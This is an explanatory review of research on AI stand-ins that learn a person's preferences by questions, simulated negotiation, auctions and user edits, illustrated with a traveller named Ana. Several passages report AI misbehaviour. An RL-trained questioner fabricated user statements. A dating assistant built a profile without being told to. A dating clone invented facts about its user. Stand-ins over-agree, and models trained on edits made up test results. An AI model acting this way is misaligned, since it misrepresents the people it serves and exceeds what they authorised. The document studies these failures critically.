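APRICOT keeps the same five candidates throughout, whereas *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) updates the set after every answer. BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that uses expected information gain to choose experiments.

BED-LLM's first test was the game 20 Questions, in which one model tries to guess the animal, celebrity or thing that another has been given. Across six questioner models and the three categories, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply telling the model to ask informative questions.

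Language models were bad at proposing candidates. When the researchers prompted a model 200 separate times for a celebrity who fitted the answers so far, it kept returning a few famous names, such as Vincent van Gogh. GPT-4o mini also proposed Rosa Parks after being told that the person was male. BED-LLM therefore prompts the model for a varied list in a single reply. It then drops any candidate for whom one of the real answers would have had a probability below 0.2, and treats the rest as equally likely. GPT-4o guessed the celebrity in 86% of games with these steps and 52% without them.

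If Ana refused the Frankfurt trip, this filter would drop the thrifty candidate, which gave that answer a probability of 0.1. The flexible and direct candidates would each get half the weight. The filter makes room for new candidates, but it is stricter than Bayes' rule. If Ana is thrifty and refused only because she was tired, the thrifty candidate's weight would rise again under Bayes' rule as she gave more answers, while the filter would keep rejecting it because of that one refusal.

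#### Learning film tastes

The second test used real ratings by 200 people from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. OpenAI's o3 summarised each person's taste in a paragraph, and a language model answered questions as someone with that taste. The questioner never saw the paragraph. It wrote candidate paragraphs, usually at least five, and compared eight multiple-choice questions each time. Every question had four options and "none of the above".

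The formula needs probabilities only for these five answers. In theory, calculating information gain as the expected drop in uncertainty about the person gives the same result. But a language model's probabilities for whole paragraphs are a poor guide to its uncertainty about someone's taste, because many different paragraphs can describe the same taste.

After each of five questions, the questioner recommended ten films, and the model playing the person rated them from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher average ratings than those of a model told to ask good questions. Choudhury and colleagues note, though, that this simpler method was more competitive here than in 20 Questions.

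They also tried choosing the question with the most uncertain answer, which uses only the first half of the formula. This did no better than simple prompting. They illustrate the problem with a question about someone's favourite ice cream, where the answer is hard to predict but doesn't help predict which films the person likes.

BED-LLM looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful mainly because of what it lets the system ask next. The system might learn little about Ana's tastes by asking who pays for her flights, but her answers about fares would then be much easier to interpret.

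### Learning from other people's preferences

The candidates don't have to come from a language model. Bose and colleagues developed CAPE, a program that uses other people's complete preference profiles to learn which preferences tend to go together. It is meant for new users, about whom an assistant has no records.

CAPE tries to learn how someone likes problems explained. For each problem, it considers 15 possible features of an explanation, such as humour or formal definitions. Users care about two to four features on average, and CAPE may ask about five. After every answer, it revises its predictions for all the features, including those it hasn't asked about. For example, if a user dislikes a conversational tone, CAPE predicts that they want formal definitions and asks about those next, but if they like a conversational tone, it asks about humour.

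In one version, the candidates are types of user, and Bayes' rule weights them as it weights the three versions of Ana. The main tests use another version, a linear regression with about 12,000 learned numbers, a tiny fraction of the number in a language model.

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on simulated users, using problems in medicine, mathematics, common sense and social situations. The scores below are averages over the four subjects. A score of 0 means the explanation suited the user no better than a generic one, and 100 means it suited them as well as one written with their full profile.

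| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Language model told to ask informative questions | 25.3 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 68.5 |
| Average user's preferences, no questions | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 80.8 |

Reinforcement learning rewarded the questioner for how well the final explanation suited the user. The questioner had 8 billion parameters, but it learned to ask much the same questions whatever the user said, and in mathematics its questions never changed. Using the average user's preferences without asking anything worked better. CAPE beat that method by only about 5 points, so comparing CAPE only with reinforcement learning would overstate the value of CAPE's questions.

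Choosing the questions well accounted for little of CAPE's improvement. After five questions, CAPE had closed 24% of the gap between the average profile and the full one. It closed 21% when it picked questions at random but made the same kind of inferences from the answers. Choosing well saved the user about one question, far less than in the example with Ana's threshold. When the researchers removed what CAPE had learned about which preferences go together, asking questions barely improved on the average profile.

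A travel version of CAPE would need preference profiles from many other travellers. It would probably do worst for people whose preferences combine in unusual ways. If most travellers who hate connections also pay for extra legroom, CAPE would predict that Ana does too and might never ask her about it.

### Answers that matter and answers that don't

Information gain doesn't measure whether an answer is useful. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter who can ask a job applicant whether they would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Each answer could provide one bit of information, but only the first is likely to matter to the recruiter.

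Decision theory instead measures the value of information by how much it improves a decision. Ana's answer about Frankfurt has value if it could change which flight the assistant buys, and none otherwise, however many bits it contains. APRICOT applies this idea when deciding whether to stop asking questions, by ignoring differences between rules that wouldn't change where the groceries go. But it chooses each question by information gain alone, so it can ask about a difference that hardly matters.

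This approach requires a decision that the person's answers could improve, and an open-ended interview may not have one. An interviewer could let a language model judge what is worth pursuing, but De Lima and Yang found that models vary greatly in this judgment. They gave 11 open-weight models 142 short arguments on controversial topics. For each argument and each of 71 topics, they asked whether the argument provided information worth pursuing, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

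The scores from most pairs of models had correlations between 0.20 and 0.60. One argument was that a multi-party system could make it harder to pass policies. All the models rated this argument worth pursuing when the topic was whether to adopt such a system. When the topic was opposing collectivism, two Llama models and a Gemma model gave it 0.97 or more, but three Qwen models gave it almost zero. The models' scores had correlations of only 0.14 to 0.34 with a standard measure of similarity, so they reflected more than how similar the argument was to the topic.

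The choice of model could therefore determine which parts of Ana's life an interview covers. An early difference can grow, because each question depends on her answer to the one before. The 11 models were either fairly small or at least a year old, so newer ones may agree more.

### Branwen's interview prompt

*Guardian Angels* describes a way to find good questions without calculating any probabilities. The user gives a language model an essay or interview and a prompt that tells it to:

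1. analyse the text;

2. brainstorm many questions for the person;

3. write several hypothetical answers to each question;

4. ask the question it considers "most interesting".

Suppose the model has read Ana's emails about travel and writes three answers she might give to each question. Its answers to "Do you like saving money on flights?" might all mean yes. Its answers to "What would make you pay extra to avoid Frankfurt?" might include one about a missed connection, one about the airport's long walks, and one in which she wouldn't pay extra at all. The second question is the better one to ask Ana because her answer could change the profile in several ways.

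Branwen used the prompt to follow up a podcast interview and to expand on memories of high school, and writes that it produced questions whose answers were highly variable and hard to predict. Some questions were so demanding that Branwen needed a break after answering them. Branwen reports no comparison with questions chosen in another way.

Looking for varied answers covers only the first half of the information gain formula. The prompt doesn't account for the second half, so the model has to rule out distractions, such as a question about ice cream, without help. Choudhury and colleagues tested a similar shortcut in 20 Questions, in which the model saw the candidates and possible questions and chose a question without calculating the gain. With GPT-4o guessing celebrities, this succeeded in 50% of games, compared with 86% when the system calculated the gain and 45% with simple prompting.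 Newer models may choose better, and an interview has purposes that a guessing game lacks, but the result is a reason to calculate the gain where possible.

Branwen's larger design, which scores several copies of a model on each real reply, would work much like Bayes' rule. It also occasionally replaces the worst copy, so a better description of Ana could enter the set later. With free-form replies, however, a copy might score well because it had learned how she writes rather than what she wants.

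### When all the candidates share a mistake

Suppose all three of Ana's candidates give a 90% chance that she would accept an overnight stop with a free hotel, but she would almost always refuse. Because the candidates agree, the expected information gain from asking her is zero, so the assistant never asks.

Even if it did ask, Bayes' rule wouldn't help, because the rule can only shift weight between existing candidates. Her refusal would multiply all three weights by 0.1, and dividing by the total would restore their previous values.

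Stand-ins built on the same language model are likely to share mistakes, because they tend to differ from one another less than people do and to fall back on the same defaults. APRICOT's 11 failures without a matching candidate illustrate this risk. Wang and colleagues also tested APRICOT in nine scenarios with a real robot. In two of them, it asked no questions and got the rule wrong. They don't explain these failures, but one possible cause is that all the candidates led to the same plan, which didn't suit the user.

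An assistant can look for signs that all the candidates share a mistake. If every candidate gave Ana's real answer a low probability, the right candidate is probably missing, and the assistant should write new ones. BED-LLM's filter would detect this automatically, because it would drop all three candidates after Ana refused the overnight stop. But the filter can use only the answers to questions the assistant has asked.

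An occasional random question would give the assistant a chance to find mistakes it has no reason to suspect. In Bose's test, random questions did almost as well as chosen ones, so making one question in five random would probably have made the results only slightly worse. A developer could also build the candidates on different underlying models so that they might make different mistakes. Neither remedy would find every gap, especially if a language model writes all the questions and none of them covers the subject that matters to Ana.

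### The problem with testing on simulated users

Wang, Choudhury and Bose all tested their systems on simulated users instead of real people. This makes the tests partly circular, because the questioner's predictions and the simulated user's answers may rest on the same assumptions. If a language model associates cheap flights with a willingness to travel overnight, the questioner will infer one from the other, and a simulated user based on a similar model will confirm it. The questioner will then score well on the test even if real travellers don't fit the pattern.

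*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) used descriptions of people's film tastes that a language model had written from their ratings. Google's Gemini 2.0 removed the details one at a time, from the most specific to the most general, and wrote a question that would recover each one. The researchers then trained a model to ask these questions in reverse order, starting with genres and working towards favourite directors.

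They then trained a second copy of the same model, Gemma 7B, to play the user, on data from the same process. In the test, the first model asked questions, the second answered from the full profile, and the researchers checked how much of the profile the questions recovered. They report that training the simulated user "significantly improves the results", so the score partly measures how well the second model answers. When the profile doesn't cover a question, the simulated user says it doesn't know, so a question that would have led a real person to mention something new adds nothing to the score.

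Choudhury and colleagues addressed part of the problem by using different language models as questioner and answerer. BED-LLM kept its advantage in 20 Questions. In the film test, its advantage was clearest when the two models came from different families, which is evidence that the method does not depend on the models behaving similarly.

But different language models are trained on much of the same text and can share assumptions about people. In the film test, a model also wrote each person's profile, and the model that answered the questions also rated the recommendations. The 200 people had rated real films, so the researchers could have hidden some of those ratings and checked whether BED-LLM predicted them.

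How the simulated user behaves can also change which method looks best. When Bose and colleagues used a cooperative simulated user that elaborated on its answers, the questioner trained by reinforcement learning made up earlier statements by the user. The simulated user accepted them, though a real person would probably have objected. For the main test, the researchers used a simulated user that gave only minimal answers. PrefDisco's developers had checked its simulated users against human judgements, but Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real people's answers are noisier and less consistent.

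Simulated users can also make a method look worse than it is. APRICOT's simulated users, for example, gave nine wrong answers. So it is hard to say how much any of these scores would rise or fall with real people.

A fairer test could use answers that people have already given. A program could choose a question from Twin-2K-500, receive one participant's recorded answer, choose another question, and then predict the answers it hadn't seen. Researchers could compare it with a program that picks questions at random and with one that always predicts the average answer. Participants wouldn't have to answer anything new, but the test would cover only questions already in the dataset. To test a question written for Ana, the assistant would have to ask her and then see whether her answer helped it predict her next booking.

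## Letting stand-ins interact with one another

Two stand-ins planning a trip together can end up in situations that nobody had thought to ask the real people about. Suppose Ana's stand-in and her sister's are choosing flights for a week in Greece, and her sister's stand-in offers to pay half the extra cost of a direct flight if Ana takes the smaller bedroom. Ana's records contain nothing about trading a bedroom for a flight, so her stand-in's reply is a guess. If the guess is good, the assistant has found a trade she might accept, and even a poor guess may be worth asking her about.

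In bargaining, disagreement and persuasion, each step depends on what somebody else has just done. Ana can say in a questionnaire how much she would pay to avoid a connection, but it is harder to find out that way whether she would stick to her answer after her sister had complained about the cost three times.

### Three arrangements

Copies of one person's stand-in can argue different sides of a decision. For example, one copy of Ana's stand-in argues for the cheap flight via Frankfurt, another argues for the direct flight, and a third chooses between them. The debate may turn up a consideration that a single question would miss, such as how tired she would be at the next morning's meeting. But every argument comes from either Ana's profile or the language model, and the third copy may just choose the side that the model argues better or the one it read last. Swapping the order of the arguments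 would show whether the order affected the choice.

Stand-ins for different people can also interact, as the two sisters' stand-ins do. The outcome then depends on two imitations, and an error in either can spoil it. If the sister's stand-in gives way too easily, Ana's stand-in never has to compromise, and we learn nothing about how Ana herself would compromise.

In other cases, stand-ins take part in a procedure, such as an auction or a vote, that turns everyone's input into one outcome. Fixed rules make the result easier to score, since researchers can put real and simulated input through the same procedure and compare the outcomes.

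### A comparison run without the personal data

In any of these arrangements, the developer needs to know which behaviour comes from the person's data and which comes from the language model. One cycle could go like this:

1. Set the scene. The developer writes down who is taking part, what each of them knows, and when the conversation ends.

2. Run it many times, because a language model's replies vary.

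3. Read half of the transcripts and list the choices that recur. Count how often each one occurs in the other half, so that a coincidence in the first half doesn't count as evidence for itself.

4. Run the same scene again with the personal data removed and everything else unchanged.

5. Keep only the choices that become clearly more or less common when the data is removed.

With two stand-ins, the developer should remove each profile separately and then both together. The table shows invented results for the sisters, with 200 counted runs in each column.

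| What happened | Both profiles | Without Ana's | Without her sister's | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agreed on a plan | 97% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| They booked direct flights | 72% | 33% | 70% | 31% |
| Ana paid most of the extra cost | 44% | 10% | 13% | 9% |

The sisters' stand-ins agree almost every time, but so do two stand-ins with no profiles, so we can't learn anything about the sisters from the agreement. Whether the stand-ins choose direct flights depends on Ana's profile. Ana's offer to pay most of the extra cost is common only when both profiles are present, perhaps because Ana is described as hating connections and her sister as short of money. A questionnaire about Ana alone would probably not have revealed this offer. With 200 runs per column, differences of up to about 10 percentage points can easily be due to chance.

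A choice can pass this test and still be wrong. If the profile says that Ana is an accountant, the model may make her careful with money because of a stereotype, and that behaviour will disappear when the profile is removed. A stricter comparison would keep her age, job and city and remove the rest of the profile. Another would give the stand-in a different traveller's profile, as He and colleagues gave their models a different annotator's examples.

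The comparison can also rule out behaviour that is accurate, since Ana may really be as agreeable as the model is by default. Only Ana can confirm whether a behaviour is right, because the comparison just shows where it came from.

### Stand-ins in a group discussion

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, asked what makes a stand-in a good representative in a group decision. Their answer is that replacing the person with the stand-in should lead to equally good outcomes. They measure the shortfall roughly as follows:

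gap = largest difference between the average payoffs with real participants and with stand-ins

A payoff is how much a participant values the outcome. The largest difference is the largest found across a chosen set of procedures and ways of scoring outcomes, and a smaller one is better.

This definition is more lenient than requiring the stand-in to say exactly what the person would. If Ana would write an angry paragraph about overnight stops and her stand-in writes "no overnight stops, please", both may lead to the same itinerary. Jarrett and colleagues prove that their definition accepts more stand-ins than exact copying does whenever part of what people say has no effect on the payoffs. The definition can also catch errors that look minor in a sentence-by-sentence comparison, because small differences can compound over several steps.

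#### Replacing one participant, or all of them

The researchers tested the idea using data from an earlier experiment in which people in the United Kingdom discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each participant wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A language model acting as mediator drafted a statement that the group might agree on. The participants criticised the draft without seeing one another's comments, and the mediator revised it.

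The stand-ins wrote only the criticisms. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on discussions involving 1,828 people. For each criticism, the model received the question, the person's written opinion and the draft, sometimes with other information about the person. The researchers tested the models on 462 other people, using questions that were not in the training data.

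The researchers replaced either one participant's criticism or the whole group's with criticism from stand-ins, and had the mediator revise the draft again. A separate model then predicted how much each replaced participant would agree with the new statement. Predicted agreement fell significantly when the stand-ins had not been fine-tuned, but little or not at all when they had.

Replacing a single person was an easy test. A larger language model compared the new statements with the originals. In these comparisons, even the weakest stand-ins fell only 13% short of the best possible result when they replaced one person, but they fell 30% short when they replaced the whole group. Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediator tends to disregard criticisms that differ greatly from the rest, so one bad stand-in may have little effect on the new statement.

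But this also makes the measure least informative about people with unusual views. If the mediator would ignore Ana's objection anyway, a stand-in that never raises it scores as well as one that does. So a small gap could mean that the procedure represents her badly whether or not she takes part.

The stand-ins could also read what the person had just written about the same question, which was a big advantage. Ana's stand-in would have no such statement about the bedroom trade. No participant read the new statements, so the finding depends on a model's prediction of what participants would have thought of them. Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement is the strongest test, and that the method is meant for trying out procedures, not for replacing people in real decisions.

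#### Simulating deliberation

Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, suggested using language models to imitate how people deliberate about values. One of his examples is how a chatbot should answer a question about abortion.

For this to work, simulated participants would have to change their minds when real ones would. Deliberative Polls, in which members of the public discuss policies, record such changes. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx used the changes in four of these polls as a standard for judging how language models influence people. In their experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six models. The participants were real people, but researchers could use the poll records to test whether stand-ins change their views in the same direction as people, and by as much.

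*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models cannot, even in principle, serve some democratic functions. If a debate is valuable partly because people take part in it, a simulation lacks that value even if it predicts the result perfectly.

### Bidding in an auction

In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of items, which is useful when the value of one item depends on whether they get another. Six items make 63 possible bundles, and few people could put a price on each. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, had a program called a proxy bid for each person. The auction works like this:

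1. Each proxy submits a list of bundles and what it thinks each is worth to its bidder.

2. The auctioneer works out who would get what, and at what price.

3. Each proxy checks whether its bidder would be satisfied. If not, it revises its list, usually after asking the bidder something, and the auction goes back to step 2.

An older kind of proxy asks the bidder only what a bundle is worth or whether they would prefer a different one at current prices. It finds out which items matter by removing them from a bundle one at a time. The best of Huang's new proxies starts with an open-ended question in ordinary language, then has a language model estimate the value of every bundle from what the bidder has said.

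The proxy cuts each estimate by a quarter, because an estimate that is too high could make the bidder overpay. If Ana's proxy estimated that she would pay €200 for a direct flight when her limit was €160, it would bid €150. But she could then lose the flight to someone who values it at €155.

Huang and colleagues measured efficiency, the total value bidders get from their bundles as a share of the highest total possible. The older proxy reached 75% efficiency after ten exchanges with each bidder. The language model needed four exchanges without the open question and two with it.

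Conversation quickly gave the proxies a rough picture but was less useful for the details. A hybrid that began with the language model and later switched to the older method also eventually reached the best allocation, but the older method alone needed about ten fewer exchanges to learn a bidder's exact values.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated all 27 bidders as well as the proxies, so this test has the same circularity as tests of question-asking programs. Huang and colleagues also gave the bidders' descriptions to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which assigned broadly similar values to the bundles. This is good evidence that the values came from the descriptions and not from something particular to GPT-4o mini.

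Those descriptions were unusually complete, though. They gave dollar values for some bundles and a procedure for valuing the others, and the software ensured that adding an item never lowered a bundle's value. A profile based on Ana's past bookings would leave much more for the model to fill in, and her answers would be less consistent. The simulated bidders also told their proxies the truth, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if people bluffed.

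*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) applies a similar idea to problems such as assigning students to courses. According to Huang and colleagues, its users were simulated too.

### Agents corrected by purchase records

Unlike the auction, an earlier system had a record of what real people had done. *AgentCF* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2023) used Amazon purchases of CDs and office products. It gave each shopper an agent, which was a language model with a written description of that shopper's tastes. Each product also had an agent, whose description covered the product and the kind of people who buy it.

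The system showed a shopper's agent two products, one the shopper had bought and a popular one they hadn't. The agent chose between them and explained its choice. If it chose wrongly, the language model rewrote the descriptions of the shopper and the product they had bought, and the agent tried again.

For example, one shopper's description included both guitar rock and dance pop, and the agent picked a Prince compilation over AC/DC's *Highway to Hell*, which the shopper had bought. The new description put more weight on classic rock and added a dislike of pop. One purchase is weak evidence of that dislike, and the correction may have made the description a worse guide to the next choice.

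To test the agents, Zhang and colleagues hid each shopper's last purchase and had the agent rank it alongside nine randomly chosen products. The table shows how often the agent ranked the real purchase first, which random guessing would do 10% of the time.

| Version | CDs | Office products |
|---|---|---|
| Basic AgentCF | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| Agent sees the real purchase and explains it, without guessing first | 12.0% | 17.3% |
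| List of past purchases in place of the shopper's description | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| Product descriptions not updated | 17.7% | 18.0% |

The second row suggests that making a prediction and finding out it is wrong teaches more than explaining a choice afterwards. With only 100 shoppers in each set, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. The agents still put the wrong product first about four times out of five.

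#### Preferences that spread between agents

The corrections let information pass from one shopper to another, because changing a product's description to reflect one buyer affects how the next shopper's agent responds to the product. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving one agent an unusual preference. Over repeated interactions, other agents with similar purchases began to express the preference too, though it was less common among agents further from the first one.

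Recommender systems rely on people with similar purchases having similar tastes, so Zhang and colleagues count this spread as a success. For a personal stand-in, it can be a fault. If Ana's profile keeps a record of the Greek trip negotiations, it could come to list her sister's wish for a hotel with a pool as Ana's own. A developer can prevent this by restoring the original profile before every run and never saving another stand-in's statements as facts about Ana.

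Zhang and colleagues also had the agents read reviews written by other agents. The agents became more willing to buy after good reviews and less willing after bad ones, and they trusted reviewers with similar tastes. The researchers say this resembles how real users behave, but they don't compare it with what these shoppers did after reading a review. Almost any language model would probably react that way, with or without a shopper's data.

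### Dating and friendship

Matchmaking is the most familiar case of stand-ins for different people meeting. Agents now talk to one another on their users' behalf to look for compatible friends, colleagues and partners. *Can AI improve your dating life?* (Hindi, 2026) says that WIRED covered this trend in 2026, and quotes Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the University of Michigan, describing online dating as a form of labour. A stand-in could do some of that work by talking to many more people than its user has time for.

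Tan, a New York Times reporter, tried several such services in 2024. On an app called Volar, his clone could message hundreds of profiles a week and go on "first dates" with other people's clones. It named favourite coffee shops and hobbies that were not his, and expressed a deep interest in the Beatles. When someone asked about books, it said he read only articles about technology. After Tan retrained it on some of his favourite novels, it claimed he had recently been to Japan.

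Tan found the conversations surprisingly formal, and they rarely helped him understand the person on the other side. If his clone liked the wrong music and the other clone was no more accurate, a good conversation between them matched two fictional characters. This is one person's experience with software from 2024, and both Volar and another cloning app he tried have since closed or stopped serving the public.

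MoltMatch, a newer service where AI agents look for matches for the people they represent, has had some of the same trouble. The News International's *Agentic AI dating era* describes a Californian, Jack Luo, whose assistant made him a profile there without being told to. He said the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

Two models may sometimes talk to each other without either person having planned it. *More Evidence Emerges That Dating Is Becoming a Bleak, AI-Powered Office Job* (Pearl, 2026) reports that one man suspected two copies of Claude had been chatting with each other. Pearl also cites a survey of 3,000 single people in Britain by Match Group, which owns dating apps. In it, 39% of respondents, and 66% of those in Generation Z, said they had used AI in some form while dating. These figures cover any use of AI, so they don't show how many people have a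 stand-in.

#### Whether the matches mean anything

None of these accounts gives evidence that a conversation between stand-ins predicts how well two people will get on. They contain anecdotes and usage figures, but no comparison between what the stand-ins concluded and what happened when the people met.

Suppose an app finds travel companions by having users' stand-ins talk to each other, and travellers rate each other after each trip. A rating reflects how generous the rater is, how easy the other person is to travel with, and how well the two suit each other. The app could predict ratings fairly well just by knowing which people everyone likes. To show that the simulated conversations are useful, it would have to predict how well two particular people suit each other, and do so better than a program that only reads both profiles.

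The test would also need to include pairs whose stand-ins didn't get on. If only approved pairs travel together and half of them enjoy it, that doesn't show the app works, because the rejected pairs might have enjoyed it just as often.

### Behaviour that belongs to the model

The main doubt about this work is that the interesting behaviour may come from the language model, which can produce eventful interactions with no real person behind them. In May 2026, the company Emergence AI put ten agents with roles such as scientist and explorer into five parallel simulated worlds. Agents in one world turned to crime within days, according to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026). Debates don't need personal data either. The prompts in *Democratic AI Constitution Round Robin Debate and Synthesis*, an online forum post, describe groups such as liberals and environmentalists in a few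 sentences each and instruct models to argue for them. A lively quarrel between Ana's stand-in and her sister's therefore doesn't show that either profile is having an effect.

The problem can be worse in self-play, where one model plays both sides. A real person who doesn't care about the Beatles will change the subject, but another copy of the same model may continue, and each reply then makes both copies more likely to stay on it. Simulations of different pairs of people can produce much the same conversation. In AgentCF, a language model given only past purchases favoured popular products and those listed near the top. Zhang's corrected agents did so less, but still showed some bias.

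#### Too much agreement

In one of Jarrett's examples, a stand-in agrees too readily. The participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The smaller fine-tuned model dropped the warning, agreed with the mediator's draft and praised its nuance. The larger one also agreed but kept the warning. This is a single example, but it shows how a group could lose its members' reservations if its stand-ins were as accommodating as the simulated customers on τ-bench.

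When two agreeable stand-ins interact, their errors combine. Suppose Ana and her sister would each object to a bad itinerary 70% of the time, independently of each other. It would get past both of them 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If their stand-ins each object only 40% of the time, again independently, it would get past both 36% of the time. That figure could be as high as 60% if the stand-ins fail to object on the same occasions, which is more likely when they run on the same model.

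#### Losing character

A stand-in for Ana may drift into acting like a helpful assistant during a conversation. In the test by Naous and colleagues, GPT-4o often slipped out of the user's role after a single question. Jarrett's stand-ins each wrote one criticism, and Huang's answered direct questions about prices and preferences, so neither study shows what happens over a long negotiation.

A developer could measure this by running stand-ins for 20 people in the same long conversation. At turns 5, 15 and 30, a program would use a single message to identify which of the 20 had written it. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. If the program's accuracy fell from well above 5% to near it, the stand-ins would have become indistinguishable. The developer should also check the stand-ins' choices, since one could keep Ana's way of writing while losing her preferences.

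Changing the underlying model may help. *Guardian Angels* proposes a design, still untested, that would use a model chosen for the range of text it can write instead of one trained to have a single assistant personality. Running the two sides on different models would at least show which behaviour depends on both sides sharing the same defaults.

### What a check has to include

Supporters of these simulations can reply that the output is only a hypothesis. Suppose a simulation suggests ten trades that Ana might make with her sister, and Ana would make only two of them. The simulation could still be worthwhile if those two would never have come up otherwise, since asking Ana about all ten takes a few minutes. The same success rate would be unacceptable if the assistant made the trades without asking her.

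This reply holds only if somebody checks the suggestions. Ana should respond to the situation before she sees what her stand-in did, so that the prediction doesn't influence her. If the suggestion is a trade, her sister has to respond too, because a deal that only one of them accepts is a failed prediction. Both should also get some situations in which the simulation predicted a refusal. Otherwise, a stand-in that agrees to everything could look accurate just because people accept many reasonable offers.

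The developer then has to compare the predictions with those from the runs without personal data, because a stand-in can score well just by predicting what most people would do.

The last comparison is with a cheaper way of finding situations to ask about. A language model could read both sisters' profiles and list possible disagreements without simulating a conversation. Ana could answer 20 questions from the simulated negotiations and 20 from the list, mixed together, and the developer could count how many answers from each source led to profile changes that improved predictions of her later choices. If the list did as well, the developer would have no reason to pay for hundreds of simulated negotiations.

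## Asking the person to confirm or correct the stand-in

Ana's stand-in predicts that she would accept the connection in Frankfurt, and the assistant now has to find out whether she would. The ways it can ask her differ widely in how much of her time they take and how easily the prediction can influence her answer.

### Forms of confirmation and correction

Approving or rejecting a predicted choice takes Ana a few seconds and gives the assistant at most one bit of information. A yes may mean that she would have picked the flight herself, that she finds it acceptable, or that she wants to get back to work. A no rules out one flight but doesn't reveal which one she would take instead. Her approval rate can also overstate the stand-in's accuracy. If 70% of its predictions are right, and Ana approves all of those and 60% of the wrong ones, she approves 88% of all predictions (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60).

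The assistant can instead show Ana two predictions and let her choose. She can't simply agree, so she has to compare them, which took the annotators in He's study just under a minute. Her choice gives only a relative preference, and she may prefer Frankfurt to Zurich but dislike both, so the assistant should also offer "neither."

Editing a draft reveals more. If the stand-in drafts a message to Ana's sister saying "I don't mind a stop", Ana might change this to "only if it saves at least €200", which gives the assistant a threshold it hadn't asked about. Editing takes minutes, but she would have spent some of that time writing the message anyway. The sentences she leaves alone are harder to interpret, because she may agree with them or just not care.

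Talking with the stand-in can bring up subjects nobody thought to list. But it is also the most tiring form, as Turchin found with his sideload, and the hardest to score. DAgger is a more structured version, in which the person says what they would have done in the stand-in's place.

Finally, Ana can answer before she sees the prediction. This takes more effort than approving one, because she has to work out the answer herself. But the prediction can't influence her answer, and the assistant can compare the two directly.

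### Learning from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, developed a way to learn from corrections that people make in the course of their work. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a hidden preference, such as a liking for bullet points, explains each edit. The program tries to describe that preference in words, which the user can read and change. Their algorithm, CIPHER, does this as follows:

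1. When a new task arrives, find the most similar past tasks and the preference description saved with each one.

2. Have a language model merge those descriptions into one.

3. Write a draft using the merged description, and let the user edit it.

4. Count the edit cost, which is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the user's version.

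5. If the cost is very low, save the description that produced the draft. Otherwise, have the language model write a new description that explains the edit, and save that.

Looking up similar tasks matters because people want different things in different situations. Ana may want chatty emails to her sister and formal ones to her employer's travel office. If CIPHER learned "informal" from the emails to her sister and applied it to everything, she would have to rewrite the ones to the travel office.

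Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarizing documents and writing emails from notes. GPT-4 played a user whose preference depended on the type of document, which the program wasn't told. The table gives the total edit cost over 200 documents, with CIPHER's best version for each task.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, learned early on | 65,218 | 24,562 |
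| Similar past edits as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Those reductions are 37% and 78% of what supplying the true preference achieved. Using one description everywhere made summaries worse than not learning at all.

Fewer edits don't prove that the program has learned the user's preferences. The version of CIPHER that did best on emails wrote a description closer to the correct preference than to the other candidates only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A vague description such as "short and friendly" could prevent many edits without matching the user's actual preference.

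The simulated user was also more diligent than most people. It checked every draft against its preference and edited any that fell short. In a small test, three people left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. But the researchers had told them which preference to edit for, so the test didn't show whether CIPHER could learn their own preferences.

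#### What an edit is evidence of

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a program can interpret the same edit. It can treat the edited text as the right answer and learn to write it. It can treat the edit as evidence only that the user prefers the edited text to the draft. Or it can ignore the wording and penalize the draft according to how much the user changed.

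Each interpretation suits a different user. If Ana is in a hurry and fixes only the worst sentence, her version is better than the draft but still not what she wants, so a program that copies it will learn to write mediocre emails. Misra and colleagues therefore train a separate model for each interpretation, along with one that combines the first two. They try the models on the user, increasingly favouring whichever one produces drafts that need the least editing. In tests adapted from Gao's two tasks, again with simulated users, this worked better than relying on a single interpretation.

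All three interpretations assume that the user's preferences explain the edit. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) used records of 30,000 patient encounters to examine how clinicians edit notes drafted by a commercial AI product. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that nothing in the model's input supports. For example, a doctor may add a test result that arrived later, and a model trained to reproduce such edits learns to make up test results.

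The same can happen to Ana's assistant. If she changes a morning flight to an afternoon one because her meeting has moved, CIPHER might record that she prefers to fly in the afternoon. The assistant could ask her why she made the change, but that removes much of the convenience of learning from edits.

Jeong and colleagues instead use a language model to split each revision into separate changes and undo those that the input doesn't support or that reflect one clinician's personal style. Models trained on the remaining changes kept much of the improvement and added little unsupported content. This test used edits simulated by GPT-5.5, because real ones are not public. A stand-in for one person would need a different filter, since it has to learn that person's personal changes.

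### Preferences that form during the question

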